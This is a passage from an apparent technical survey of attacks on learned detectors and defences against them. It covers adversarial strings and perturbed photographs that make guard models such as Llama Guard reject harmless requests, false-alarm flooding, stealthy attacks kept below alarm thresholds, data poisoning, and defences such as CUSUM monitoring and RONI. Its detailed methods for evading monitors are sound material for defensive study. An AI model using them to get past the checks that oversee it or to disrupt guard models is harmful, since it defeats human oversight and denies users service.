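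When the attacker had access to the model's parameters, the attack made Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, reject 97.4% of harmless requests in one setting. The added strings averaged 30 characters, used only English words and came at the end of the request. Newer versions of Llama Guard were more vulnerable than older ones. When the string could appear anywhere in the request, the success rate was 53.5% on the first version, 79.6% on the second and 83.5% on the third.

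Attackers without access to the parameters did less well. By testing strings and observing the responses, they got Llama Guard 3 to reject 85.1% of requests, GPT-3.5 to reject 52.7% and GPT-4o to reject 15.5%. A string made for Llama Guard 3 worked on GPT-4o only 0.7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resisted because it reasons step by step, but they did not test this, and GPT-4o isn't usually classed as a reasoning model. All these models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current services.

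Two defences the researchers tried reduced the attack's success, but they also cut the share of harmful requests the guard models caught to below 30% and raised the false-positive rate on ordinary requests above 10%. An owner who hastily installed either defence could make the detector unusable, which is the attacker's goal.

The hardest part for the attacker is changing the template. Zhang and colleagues propose exploiting a flaw in the user's software or tricking users into downloading a bad template. An attacker who can edit files on someone's computer has many other ways to cause trouble, though most are easier to trace. The attack would also block requests only from users with the altered template, so the service's owners might see no general failure and have no reason to switch off the guard model.

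Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, describe an attack that makes a guard model reject ordinary requests without the attacker having access to users' computers. The attacker slightly alters harmless photographs and posts them on public websites. When people download a photograph and use it in a request, for instance to edit it or ask a question about it, the guard model rejects the request. The paper calls this threat unexplored, although Zhang and colleagues had studied it for text two years earlier.

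The attacker cannot know what a user will write alongside the photograph, so the alteration has to work with any text. Shi and colleagues changed the pixels to minimise

−log Pr(unsafe) + λ · L_distill

The first term is small when the guard model is confident that the request is unsafe. The second is small when the model's internal representation of the photograph resembles those of a varied set of unsafe images. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Using more unsafe images raised the success rate from 38% with one image to 85% with 100.

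The researchers tested four guard models on photographs from two public collections, sampling 100 from each and keeping those that one of the models classed as safe. After the researchers altered the photographs by up to 16 levels out of 255 per colour channel, the models rejected between 75.6% and 85.9% of realistic requests containing them. The attacker could also choose which label the model gave. When the attacker aimed for violent crime, the version of Llama Guard 3 that handles images gave that label to about 80% of requests. It gave a label for sex-related crime about as often when that was the aim.

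Photographs made for one guard model rarely worked on another, with success rates of 0.7% to 3.7%. Shi and colleagues present this as an advantage for a company that wants to disrupt a competitor without affecting its own service. It also seriously limits the attack, because the attacker needs the parameters of the exact model the competitor uses. Common image processing offered only partial protection. With smaller changes of up to 8 levels, compressing the files reduced success from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing reduced it to 61.4%.

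The attacker also depends on strangers to spread the photographs. On a service with a million requests a day, causing 9,000 false alarms at a success rate of 84% would take about 10,700 requests containing altered photographs, or roughly one in 93. Someone who runs an image library used by many customers might manage that, but a person who posts a few hundred pictures probably would not.

Shi and colleagues write that users frustrated by blocked requests may disable the safety mechanism, which would mean the attack had succeeded in disabling it. They measured how often the guard models rejected photographs but did not study what users or owners did next.

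### Disabling a detector in order to hide

An attacker may want a detector disabled only long enough to get one harmful event past it. A flood of false alarms does this most simply when it leads the owners to switch the detector off. If they keep it running, the flood can still help the attacker in two ways.

Analysts may miss the real alarms among the false ones. Suppose the team in the running example can check 1,090 alarms a day, which is normally all of them. If a flood raises the total to about 10,090, the team can check only 10.8%. If the decoys look like real intrusions and the team picks alarms at random, it will find about 10 of the 90 intrusions the detector caught. The chance that someone notices a given intrusion falls from 90% to about 10%, even though the detector still catches 90% of them.

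Owners may instead raise the threshold until the number of alarms is manageable. This works if the decoys score lower than real intrusions, but an attacker can design decoys that score just as high. If all the alarms have similar scores, a threshold that removes nine-tenths of the false ones also removes nine-tenths of the correct ones, and the owners again see about 10 intrusions.

Limits on computing time create a similar choice. Gu and colleagues tested a limit on how many objects the tracker accepts from each frame, which largely restored its speed but discarded some real detections. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Shield to Target* that when a guard model runs out of time, letting unchecked actions through allows harm, while blocking them denies service to legitimate users. The first policy helps an attacker who wants to get something past the guard, and the second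 helps one who wants to disrupt the service.

The idea that false alarms provide cover is much older than learned detectors. Axelsson cites a 1948 source for the advice that a burglar should try to get past an electronic alarm while a building is in normal use. The burglar doesn't have to cause any false alarms, because the staff are already used to them at those times and are more likely to be lax if the burglar sets off the alarm.

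The 2013 theft of about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target followed a similar course. In 2014, Bloomberg Businessweek's *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* reported that the company's security software had raised alarms about the thieves' malware before the card data left the network. Target said its team had looked at the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up. The case is good evidence that a correct alarm can fail to stop an intrusion, but it is not evidence of flooding, since the public accounts do not describe the thieves sending decoys.

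There is only weak evidence that attackers have deliberately flooded a learned detector to get it switched off. People built tools for flooding, such as Stick and Snot, but their existence doesn't show how often anyone used them in a real intrusion. A burst of false alarms before a break-in wouldn't prove intent either, because scanning a network for weaknesses also sets off many alarms. Investigators would need more specific evidence, such as decoys that served no other purpose or messages in which the attackers discussed the plan.

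## Why a disabled detector is noticed and a hidden attacker is not

A security team that gets ten times its usual number of alarms knows that something is wrong. A team whose detector has just missed an intruder sees an ordinary day. The claim that disabling attacks alert defenders while hiding attacks don't rests on five premises:

1. Owners give up on a detector only after it has made many errors.
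2. Many errors change things the owners already see, such as the number of alarms, the number of complaints and the measured accuracy.
3. Somebody is watching these things and will understand what a change in them means.
4. A hiding attacker needs few errors, because only their own events have to pass.
5. A miss leaves no record in the detector's own output.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that a disabling attack reveals itself, and premises 4 and 5 imply that a hiding attack does not. Premise 3 is much weaker than premise 2, which is nearly true by definition when the attacker wants owners to lose trust in the detector, since nobody loses trust over errors they haven't seen.

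### What the alarm count shows

The hypothetical network detector raises about 1,090 alarms on a normal day, of which 90 are correct. The total varies by chance. If events raise alarms independently, the daily count roughly follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation (the usual measure of random variation) is the square root of its average. Here that is about 33, so the count falls between 1,057 and 1,123 on roughly two days in three.

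| What the attacker does | Alarms a day | Change | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides 10 of the 90 detected intrusions | 1,080 | −10 | 0.3 |
| Hides all 90 | 1,000 | −90 | 2.7 |
| Doubles the false-positive rate | 2,090 | +1,000 | 30 |
| Raises the false-positive rate tenfold | 10,090 | +9,000 | 270 |

Nobody could spot the loss of ten alarms in one day's count. Owners who knew the exact normal average could add up the daily counts, but the shortfall would take about 100 days to reach three standard deviations. If the ten hidden intrusions came on top of the usual 100, the count wouldn't fall at all. Even if an attacker hid all 90, a count that low would occur by chance about once in 300 days.

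Real alarms are not independent. A single network scan can set off hundreds, and there are fewer on holidays. If alarms always came in bursts of 50, the standard deviation would be about 233 instead of 33. The tenfold increase would still be 39 standard deviations and very hard to miss, but doubling the false-positive rate would be an increase of only about 4 standard deviations. Bursts therefore make hiding even easier and a moderate flood less noticeable.

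### Trouble that owners don't recognise as an attack

An attacker can raise the number of false alarms slowly. At 1% a day, the number grows tenfold in about 231 days. The expected daily rise never exceeds about one standard deviation of the day's count. Owners who compare today's count with yesterday's therefore see nothing unusual, though they would see the increase if they compared it with counts from the same week last year. Barreno and colleagues warn that gradual attacks on a detector's training may be difficult to detect, and this applies whether the attacker wants to disable the detector or hide from it.

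The attacker can also aim at one victim. Suppose one department produces 5,000 of the company's million daily events. If the department's false-positive rate rises tenfold, it gets 50 false alarms a day instead of 5, and its staff may soon ask to be exempted from the detector. The company's total rises by only 45, or 1.4 standard deviations. In the focused attack on a spam filter, the only important error may be one blocked message that the recipient doesn't know about.

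Some owners fix the number of alarms at what their staff can check and set the threshold to match. A flood of high-scoring decoys then leaves the count at 1,090 but lowers the share of alarms that are correct, which the owners discover only if they record the result of each check. Accuracy on a held-out set doesn't reveal a flood either, because the attacker hasn't changed the trained detector. That accuracy can reveal poisoning if the owners collected the test examples before the attack.

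Engineers can notice an obvious change without knowing what caused it, because a faulty software update, a broken sensor or drift can also produce thousands of false alarms. The base-rate problem applies here too. If a company has ten such surges a year from innocent causes and one from an attack every ten years, only about 1% of its surges are attacks, so an engineer who assumes that a surge is a fault will nearly always be right.

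On the rare occasion when the engineer is wrong to assume an ordinary fault, the mistake helps the attacker. The owners aren't looking for an intruder, so they may switch the detector off for repairs or retrain it on recent data that the attacker has poisoned. There seems to be little evidence of how often this happens. Barreno and colleagues write that detecting attacks "can be difficult even when the adversary is not attempting to conceal them", but this is their judgement, not an experimental result.

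### Hiding attacks that leave traces

Premise 4 fails when the attacker needs many probes or a lot of poisoned data. In one of Lowd and Meek's spam experiments, finding 20 useful words took 4,262 test messages. If an attacker sent the network detector that many probes in a day and half of them raised alarms, the daily alarm count would rise by about 2,100, or 65 standard deviations. That is more conspicuous than doubling the false-positive rate. If the attacker spread the same probes over 100 days, they would add about 21 alarms a day, well within ordinary variation.

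Barreno and colleagues suggest that systematic probing might also appear as a sudden cluster of events near the detector's decision boundary. They compare this to detecting port scans, where attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Poisoning can be even more conspicuous. Graham-Cumming's attack would have multiplied a mail server's traffic by about 35.

Premise 5 is true of the detector's output, but victims may learn of a miss in other ways. People who find spam in their inbox know the filter missed it, and a cardholder who sees an unfamiliar charge can tell the bank. Someone whose data has been copied by a thief may notice nothing. How long an attack stays hidden therefore depends partly on the kind of harm it does.

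An attacker who only wants to cause damage also has reason to hide. In *Centrality-based Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems*, Nguyen, Hertzberg and Teixeira (2026) assume that defenders who detect an attack on linked control systems will quickly shut down the affected communication channels. The attacker then gains nothing further and probably loses whatever they invested in learning about the system and breaking into it. In their model, the attacker causes as much disruption as possible while keeping every monitored signal below its alarm threshold.

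### How much damage fits below the threshold

An attacker who stays below the threshold has to give something up. For industrial plants, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, propose a way to measure how much. Their attacker knows the detector's model, test and threshold. A detection rate is useless against such an attacker, who will choose an attack that stays below the threshold wherever the owners set it, so the rate is always zero. Urbina and colleagues instead compare detectors on two quantities:

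- the largest deviation that an undetected attack can cause per unit of time, such as how fast it can change the acidity of water
- the average time between false alarms when there is no attack

When detectors have the same time between false alarms, the better one allows less deviation. Measuring false alarms by time is also clearer than using a percentage, which can look low even when false alarms are frequent. The network detector's 0.1% rate means one false alarm every 86 seconds.

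The damage an attacker can do depends heavily on whether the detector remembers past readings. A "stateless" test raises an alarm whenever a single residual r, the gap between the predicted and reported readings, reaches a threshold τ, so the attacker can report a value almost τ away from the prediction every time. A "stateful" test adds up the evidence. The best known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

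Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + rₖ − δ)

The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The owners set δ a little above the typical residual, which keeps S near zero in normal operation. An attacker can raise S to h once without an alarm, but after that each false reading can differ from the prediction by only δ. If each prediction starts from the last reported reading, N false readings can add up to a deviation of about Nτ under the stateless test and h + Nδ under CUSUM. The CUSUM total is usually much smaller, because τ has to exceed nearly all normal residuals while δ only has to exceed the average one.

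Urbina and colleagues tested this in a room-sized water treatment plant. The attacker made a tank's sensor report a level that rose more slowly than the real one. The controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so the attacker needs the reported level to be 0.3 metres below the real one. The stateless test prevented an overflow only at very low thresholds, which caused many false alarms. CUSUM prevented an overflow with one false alarm about every 170 minutes. Urbina and colleagues call that rate tolerable, though it comes to more than eight false alarms a day for one tank. The figure also comes from only eight hours of normal operation, which would have contained about three false alarms.

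The water's pH was harder to protect. The CUSUM test, using a linear model of the process, caught every attack the researchers first tried. But an attacker who adapted to a linear model could bring the pH below 5, acidic enough to damage the plant's filter membranes, in under three minutes. The best nonlinear model extended this to just over five minutes, and no model prevented it. Catching every attack that ignores the detector is therefore weak evidence that the detector will catch an attacker who adapts to it.

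A slower attack may do more damage in total because it lasts longer. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) defines damage as the size of the change the attacker makes, multiplied by the average time until detection. Take a signal with random noise of unit variance, and let μ be the change in its average and γ the average time between false alarms. A classical approximation puts the time to detection under CUSUM at 2 ln γ ÷ μ², so the damage is

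μ × 2 ln γ ÷ μ² = 2 ln γ ÷ μ

By this formula, halving the change doubles the damage. This stops being true for tiny changes, because the detector then takes about as long to react as it takes to raise a false alarm. The damage is then about μγ, which falls as μ shrinks, so the attacker does the most damage with a change of intermediate size.

The classical approximation assumes that μ does not depend on γ. An attacker who knows how cautious the owners are about false alarms can choose μ so that the attack looks more like normal operation as γ grows. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) argues that the classical results no longer hold in that case. Owners who rely on them may misjudge how long an attack will last.

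### Stealth against any detector

These calculations depend on which test the owners use. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) defines stealth in a way that covers every possible test. It compares the probability distribution of a plant's sensor readings under attack with their distribution in normal operation. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D, measures the difference between the two and is zero when they are identical.

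An attack is strictly stealthy if D is zero, and no detector can then do better than random guessing. An attack is ε-stealthy only if D divided by the number of readings, k, is at most ε in the long run. If a detector must keep its miss rate against an ε-stealthy attack below a fixed limit, its probability of a false alarm can fall no faster than roughly e^(−εk) as k grows.

Bai and colleagues measure harm as the extra error in the controller's predictions of the plant's output. For a plant with one output, the extra error is at most d − 1, where d is the solution of

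d = 2ε + 1 + ln d, with d ≥ 1

The table gives the limit for several values of ε. An extra error of 1 equals the normal variance of the gap between predictions and readings.

| ε | Largest extra error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 3.5 |

For small ε the limit is close to 2√ε, so it rises most steeply near ε = 0. An attacker who accepts even a slight risk of detection can do far more harm than one who accepts none. On many plants, the attacker can reach the limit by adding suitably shaped random noise to the control commands, and needs no live information other than those commands.

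A small ε doesn't guarantee that an attack will stay hidden. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) criticises a definition of this kind because it lets the total divergence grow with every reading, so a detector may eventually accumulate enough evidence to reveal the attack. With ε at 0.01, the total could reach 10 after 1,000 readings, and e^(−10) is about 0.00005. At one reading a second, the best possible detector could detect the attack with near certainty within about 17 minutes. The paper proposes a stricter definition, which puts a fixed limit on the total divergence however long the attack lasts.

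The first row of the table means that a perfectly hidden attacker does no harm. This result assumes that the plant is linear with Gaussian noise, that the attacker replaces the control commands but leaves the sensors alone, and that no sequence of commands can move the plant without affecting its readings. Urbina and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators can report exactly what the detector expects while driving the plant into any unsafe state.

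An attacker may not need that much control. Hassan and Sandberg (2025), in *On the Stealth of Unbounded Attacks Under Non-Negative-Kernel Feedback*, study false data added to a single sensor. Their systems contain integrators, components whose output accumulates their input over time, as position accumulates velocity. The false data grows in proportion to tᵃ, where t is time, and the detector monitors only the controller's output. For a certain class of stable systems with q integrators, Hassan and Sandberg prove that the disturbance in that output stays bounded if a ≤ q and fades away if a < q.

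In a vehicle whose position depends on force through two integrators, for example, an attacker could make the position sensor's error grow steadily. The controller would correct for the apparent deviation and steer the vehicle increasingly off course, while its commands gradually returned to normal. A second, independent position sensor would reveal the error. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, 2026) proposes adding small deliberate changes to the control commands to expose compromised sensors, but tests this only in simulation.

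### Harm and alarms in an experiment

How much harm an attacker can do without raising an alarm is partly an empirical question. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, using recordings from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels. One set of models predicted the condition of the rig's cooler, valve, pump and accumulator. A separate detector checked whether the channels were consistent with one another.

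In the main comparison, the attacker controlled one or two channels and could scale or shift their readings within a fixed budget. Chebolu and colleagues counted an attack as harmful if it turned a correct prediction into a falsely reassuring one, such as reporting that a worn cooler was working at full efficiency. They repeated the test on five divisions of the data, and the table gives the lowest and highest results.

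| How the attacker chooses the change | Harmful errors | Attacks that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest effect on the prediction, ignoring the detector | the highest rate of all | 94.8–98.1% |
| Least visible to the detector, ignoring harm | 5.1–7.3% | 18.7–41.7% |
| Least visible for a given amount of harm | 11.9–16.9% | 30.9–53.2% |

The most harmful type of attack raised an alarm most often, as the visibility argument would predict, but probably not because of the harm it caused. Random changes raised an alarm almost as often, in 89.3% to 96.5% of cases. Neither type of attack took the detector into account, and attackers who did so avoided an alarm about half the time or more. The attack in the last row caused about twice as many harmful errors as the one above it, though it also set off more alarms.

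To explain the difference, Chebolu and colleagues calculate the least evidence an attacker must reveal per unit of harm. Let b be the change to the compromised channels, Jb the resulting change in the detector's residuals, and u·b the resulting change in the prediction. For small changes, the score is

Γ = the smallest possible size of Jb, subject to u·b = 1

A score of zero means that the attacker can change the prediction without noticeably changing the residuals. The score depends on both what the attacker wants to falsify and which sensors they control. For one pair of sensors, measuring temperature and vibration, the score was about 450 times as high for the cooler as for the accumulator. An attacker who controlled those two sensors could therefore falsify the accumulator's condition far more easily than the cooler's without being detected.

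Ordinary tests can miss such blind spots. One version of the detector caught 82.8% of random changes to a single channel, but when Chebolu and colleagues examined groups of one to four channels, it had a score of zero for 64.7% of the combinations of channels and prediction task. A version that kept all the residual information had no such blind spots. The scores apply only to small changes, so a low score doesn't prove that a full attack will succeed. Chebolu and colleagues therefore ran actual attacks on the complete system before counting a failure.

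The experiment used recordings from a laboratory rig, and the attackers in the main tests had full knowledge of the models. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of normal validation cycles exceeded it, which is 50 times the network detector's false-positive rate. Owners who couldn't tolerate so many false alarms would have to raise the threshold, and they would then catch fewer of these attacks.

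## Monitoring that reveals an attempt to disable the detector

Owners who regularly measure a detector's performance have a good chance of noticing an attempt to disable it. Vassilev and colleagues write in the NIST taxonomy that standard performance metrics usually reveal availability poisoning because it degrades them so much. They add that finding the attack only during testing or deployment "may be less desirable", and the defences they list are meant to stop the poisoning before or during training.

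A disabling attack can succeed even when it is obvious, so owners need to notice it while they still have a better option than switching the detector off. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. According to Vassilev and colleagues, users poisoned it in less than 24 hours and Microsoft immediately took it down. Tay wasn't a detector, but an attacker trying to disable a spam filter would succeed if its owner responded the same way.

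### Which measurements move

The metrics in the NIST taxonomy include accuracy, precision, recall (the share of harmful events the detector catches) and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. How much they change depends on the mix of harmful and harmless events in the test. Suppose poisoning raises the hypothetical network detector's false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1% but does not change its recall. The table compares how the metrics change on the company's real traffic and on a held-out set in which half the events are harmful.

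| Metric | Real traffic, before and after | Half-harmful test set, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.1% → 1% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Recall | 90% → 90% | 90% → 90% |
| Precision | 8.3% → 0.9% | 99.9% → 98.9% |
| F1 | 15.1% → 1.8% | 94.7% → 94.2% |
| Accuracy | 99.9% → 99.0% | 95.0% → 94.5% |

Accuracy on the half-harmful set falls by about half a point while false alarms on real traffic grow tenfold. Owners would do better to track the false-positive rate at the threshold they use, and to calculate from it the precision at the real base rate.

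The taxonomy also mentions the area under the curve, which is the probability that a random harmful event scores higher than a random harmless one. Poison that raises every score by the same amount doesn't change this probability, even if it pushes most harmless events over the threshold. The dictionary attack partly has this effect, since it raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail.

Tests on held-out data can't reveal a flood of decoys, but owners can look for one by checking a random sample of live alarms. In a sample of 100, they would normally find about eight correct alarms. If false alarms rose tenfold, they would find about one. If false alarms had not increased, a sample would contain at most one correct alarm only about once in 550 times.

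Recent experiments broadly support the NIST statement about poisoning. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, gave random wrong labels to 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images in two standard collections. Two linear models lost up to about 7 percentage points of accuracy. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points, which could easily be chance with 2,000 test images. Backdoors succeeded at least 96.7% of the time on every model but never lowered accuracy by more than 3.3 points. Some of the models trained on wrong labels lost less than that, so owners can't tell from a modest fall in accuracy which kind of attack they are facing.

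Those images showed handwritten digits and clothes. In *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) tested intrusion detectors for internet-connected devices and found that wrong labels cut accuracy by up to 40%. Random forests and boosted trees were more robust. On one data set, the random forest had an accuracy of 99.29% but an F1 of only 74.24% before any poisoning, another case in which accuracy alone overstates performance.

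### A test set out of the attacker's reach

Measurements of a detector are reliable only if the test set is. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis point out in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) that an attacker may be able to poison the validation and test data as well as the training data. This can easily happen if owners collect new examples and randomly set some aside for testing. In the label-spoofing attack on Android detectors, for instance, some of the spoofed apps would end up in the test set labeled "malicious". The test would then count the poisoned detector as correct when it flagged harmless apps.

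Owners therefore need test examples that they collected before the attack or whose labels they have checked independently. People who can submit training data should not be able to add to or change these examples.

Even slight contamination may matter. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests of five defences that compare training data with a supposedly clean reference set, all of which failed badly once less than 1% of that set was poisoned. Checking the set by eye wasn't reliable either, because 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that had slightly altered content and correct labels. Those images were designed to look normal, though, and a person would easily spot an email that contains a whole dictionary.

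A protected test set also goes out of date. Owners can keep the old examples, add a newly checked batch every few months and report the results for each batch separately, because a single average would let good results on old examples hide poor results on new ones.

### Noticing a gradual rise

The cumulative-sum rule, which the tests on industrial plants applied to sensor readings, can also reveal a slow rise in false alarms. Each day, owners subtract a baseline b and an allowance δ from the number of alarms and add the result to a running total, which they reset to zero if it becomes negative. A total above a limit h triggers a warning.

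Suppose the network detector usually raises 1,090 false alarms a day, and an attacker adds 10 on the first day, 20 on the second and so on. The owners set δ to 16.5, half the usual standard deviation of 33, and h to 165, five standard deviations. The table uses the average count and ignores random variation.

| Day | Extra alarms | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 17 |
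| 4 | 40 | 40.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 74 |
| 6 | 60 | 117.5 |
| 7 | 70 | 171 |

The cumulative sum passes its limit on day 7. A simpler rule, which warns when one day's count is more than three standard deviations above normal, requires 99 extra alarms and so gives no warning until day 10. The cumulative sum also gives false warnings less often. With no attack, the one-day rule would give one about every 740 days and the cumulative sum about every 940, by a standard approximation.

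The cumulative sum's advantage over the one-day rule grows as the attacker slows down. If false alarms increase by only one a day, the cumulative sum gives a warning on day 35 and the one-day rule on day 100. Both warnings come later when alarms arrive in bursts. With bursts of 50, the standard deviation is about 233, and owners who scaled their limits to match would detect the original attack on day 27 with the cumulative sum and on about day 70 with the one-day rule.

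All these figures assume that b stays fixed. Many monitoring systems instead compare each day's count with a recent average, to adapt to ordinary growth. If b is the average of the previous seven days, it includes most of the attacker's earlier increases. With a steady rise of 10 a day, the count soon settles at 40 above this moving baseline. The one-day rule never gives a warning, but the cumulative sum still does, on day 11.

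A patient attacker can get past both rules. If the attacker raises the daily number of false alarms by four each day, the count stays only 16 above the seven-day average. This is just under the allowance of 16.5, so the cumulative sum stays at zero. After a year, there would be 1,460 extra false alarms a day, and precision would have fallen from 8.3% to 3.5%. With a fixed baseline, the cumulative sum would have triggered a warning on day 13.

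*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), a study of anomaly detection under gradual drift, measures all its detectors against a baseline from before the drift began. But a baseline that never changes will eventually trigger warnings about harmless growth. If the company's alarms grew by 10% a year, the cumulative sum would probably pass its limit within about three months. The owners would then need to find out why the count had risen before resetting the baseline. This takes some work a few times a year, but it keeps the baseline from rising without anyone checking the cause.

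### Testing each message before training on it

Change detection can only find damage after it has begun. In Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), Nelson and colleagues test each new message before the spam filter learns from it. (The NIST taxonomy expands the acronym as "Region of Non-Interest", apparently by mistake.) The test has five steps:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from mail the owners already have.
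2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Count how many more mistakes the second filter makes on the 50 validation messages.
4. Repeat this with four more random draws and average the results.
5. Leave the new message out of the training data if the average harm is too great.

The training set is small because a single message would hardly affect a filter trained on thousands. Here the new message makes up nearly 5% of the second filter's training data.

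Nelson and colleagues tried this on 120 ordinary spam messages and on 15 repetitions of each of seven versions of the dictionary attack. The method caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam. Each attack message caused the filter to misjudge, on average, at least 6.8 more of the roughly 25 legitimate messages in the validation set. Ordinary spam never caused an average increase of more than 4.4, so any threshold between the two values would have separated all the attack messages from the ordinary spam.

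RONI failed against the focused attack because the message the attacker wants blocked hasn't arrived yet and the validation set contains nothing similar. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes a targeted version that measures only the effect on the target, but owners can use it only if they know the target. The paper also warns that poison may get past both versions if each example does little harm by itself and the damage appears only when the detector learns from all of them together. A dictionary split among thousands of short messages might have this property, though Nelson and colleagues didn't test one.

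The test takes ten training runs and 500 classifications per message. For 10,000 messages, that is 100,000 runs on 20 or 21 messages each, or roughly 200 times the work of training the filter once on all of them. This is probably practical for a spam filter that only counts words. A large neural network can't learn anything useful from 20 examples, and retraining it on a realistic number for every new file would take far too much computation.

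RONI can also reject honest data. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) tested it on a handwritten-digit model trained jointly by many participants. The validation set contained an even mix of digits, but the participants' data did not. RONI gave negative scores to everyone except one honest participant, so it would have rejected nearly all the honest contributions along with the attack. In a company, RONI might reject mail from a new department or in a language that few employees use.

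### Screening and robust training

Later defences screen the whole training set at once and remove examples that look out of place. This takes less computation than testing examples one by one, but *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that common versions rest on the assumption that poison lies far from clean data.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes attacks that violate this assumption. The attacks were tested against five screening rules, which remove examples that are, for instance, far from the average of their class, far from their nearest neighbours or badly fitted by a model trained on all the data. None of the earlier attacks tested could get past these rules. The new attacks placed poisoned examples close together, so that each had near neighbours, and kept each example within the limits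 set by the other rules. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24%.

The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the defence, which few real attackers would. More importantly, the detector's owners would easily notice an error rate of 24%. The poison got past the screening, but a test on protected held-out data would have exposed the damage, so the two checks are worth combining.

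Robust training is designed to limit the effect of poisoned examples that get into the training data. One method divides the data into separate subsets, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. A poisoned example affects only the model trained on its subset. If 80 of 100 models vote that a message is legitimate, an attacker has to change at least 30 votes to produce a tie, which takes at least one poisoned example in each of 30 subsets.

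That guarantee does little against the dictionary attack. If the owners randomly divided 10,000 messages and the 101 attack messages into 100 subsets, about 64 subsets would receive at least one attack message. Attack messages would make up about 1% of each of those subsets, a share that was enough to ruin the original filter. An attacker could therefore still mislead a majority of the models.

Other methods change how the model learns. Some ignore the training examples with the largest errors, although Koh and colleagues showed that poisoned examples needn't have large errors. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) proposes a spam filter that divides spam into several types, each with its own word frequencies. The attacker's messages can then form their own type instead of distorting the word frequencies for all spam.

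Recent tests of screening mostly concern attacks that try to leave overall accuracy intact. Han and colleagues' method requires experts to have already confirmed a few training images as clean and a few as poisoned, so owners must find some of the poison before they can use it. The method scores every other image by averaging these verdicts, giving the most weight to the confirmed images most similar to it. In the tests without backdoor triggers on one standard image collection, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images while discarding less than 2% of the training data.

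*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) reports a statistical test that detects even subtle poisoned data with correct labels, but the minimum amount of clean data it requires is unknown. Results for malware detectors are less encouraging. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues poisoned detectors to make them misjudge chosen programs, including harmless ones. The attack still succeeded 82% of the time against the strongest of six defences. Average F1 on clean data fell by at most 0.15 percentage points, so the usual metrics wouldn't have revealed the attack. A software company whose product was suddenly flagged as malware would probably notice before the detector's owners did.

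### Going back to an earlier version

Owners who have kept earlier versions of the detector can restore one when a new version fails, instead of switching the detector off. The cumulative sum helps them choose which version to restore, because the change probably began soon after the last day on which the sum was zero, which was day 1 in the example. This estimate can be a few days late, so it makes sense to choose a version from well before that day.

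A detector's owners also have to remove the poison from their stored data. If the owners of a spam filter restored last month's version but kept the 101 dictionary messages, the next retraining would ruin it again. Detectors that learn continuously and retrain on a saved sample of old data have a similar problem. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) notes that such a detector reuses its sample at every update, so corrupting the sample once affects all later versions.

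Finding the poison is much easier if the owners have recorded when each training example arrived, who supplied it and where its label came from. They can retrain with a different week's data left out each time and check whether the false-positive rate on the protected test set returns to normal. For a year of data this takes 52 training runs, or about six if all the poison is in one week and they can halve the set of suspect weeks with each run. Testing whole batches can also expose poison that does little harm one example at a time.

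Vassilev and colleagues describe a related technique called poison forensics, which traces an attack discovered during deployment back to the training examples responsible for it. Miller and colleagues consider attacks much harder to detect when the data may have been poisoned from the start and no time stamps or other records show which part is clean.

Owners can avoid many of these repairs by running a retrained detector beside the old one before replacing it. Only the old one raises alarms, but both score the same live events, so a busy day or a holiday can't explain a difference in how many they flag. If the new version's false-positive rate is 0.2% instead of 0.1%, it will flag about 1,000 more events a day. Analysts can then check a sample of the events on which the two disagree.

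*Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) uses a comparison of this sort to look for backdoors. The baseline is a distilled model, which is trained to imitate another model's outputs. Small differences could still add up over many updates, so owners should occasionally compare a new version with one from a year ago as well as with the previous one.

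### Telling an attack from drift

Running the versions side by side also helps explain a rise in false alarms. The table shows what the owners could expect in three simple cases if they have just retrained the detector and kept the old version.

| Cause | Old version on recent events | Retrained version on recent events | Retrained version on the protected test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood of decoys, kept out of the training data | many false alarms | many false alarms | about as good as before |
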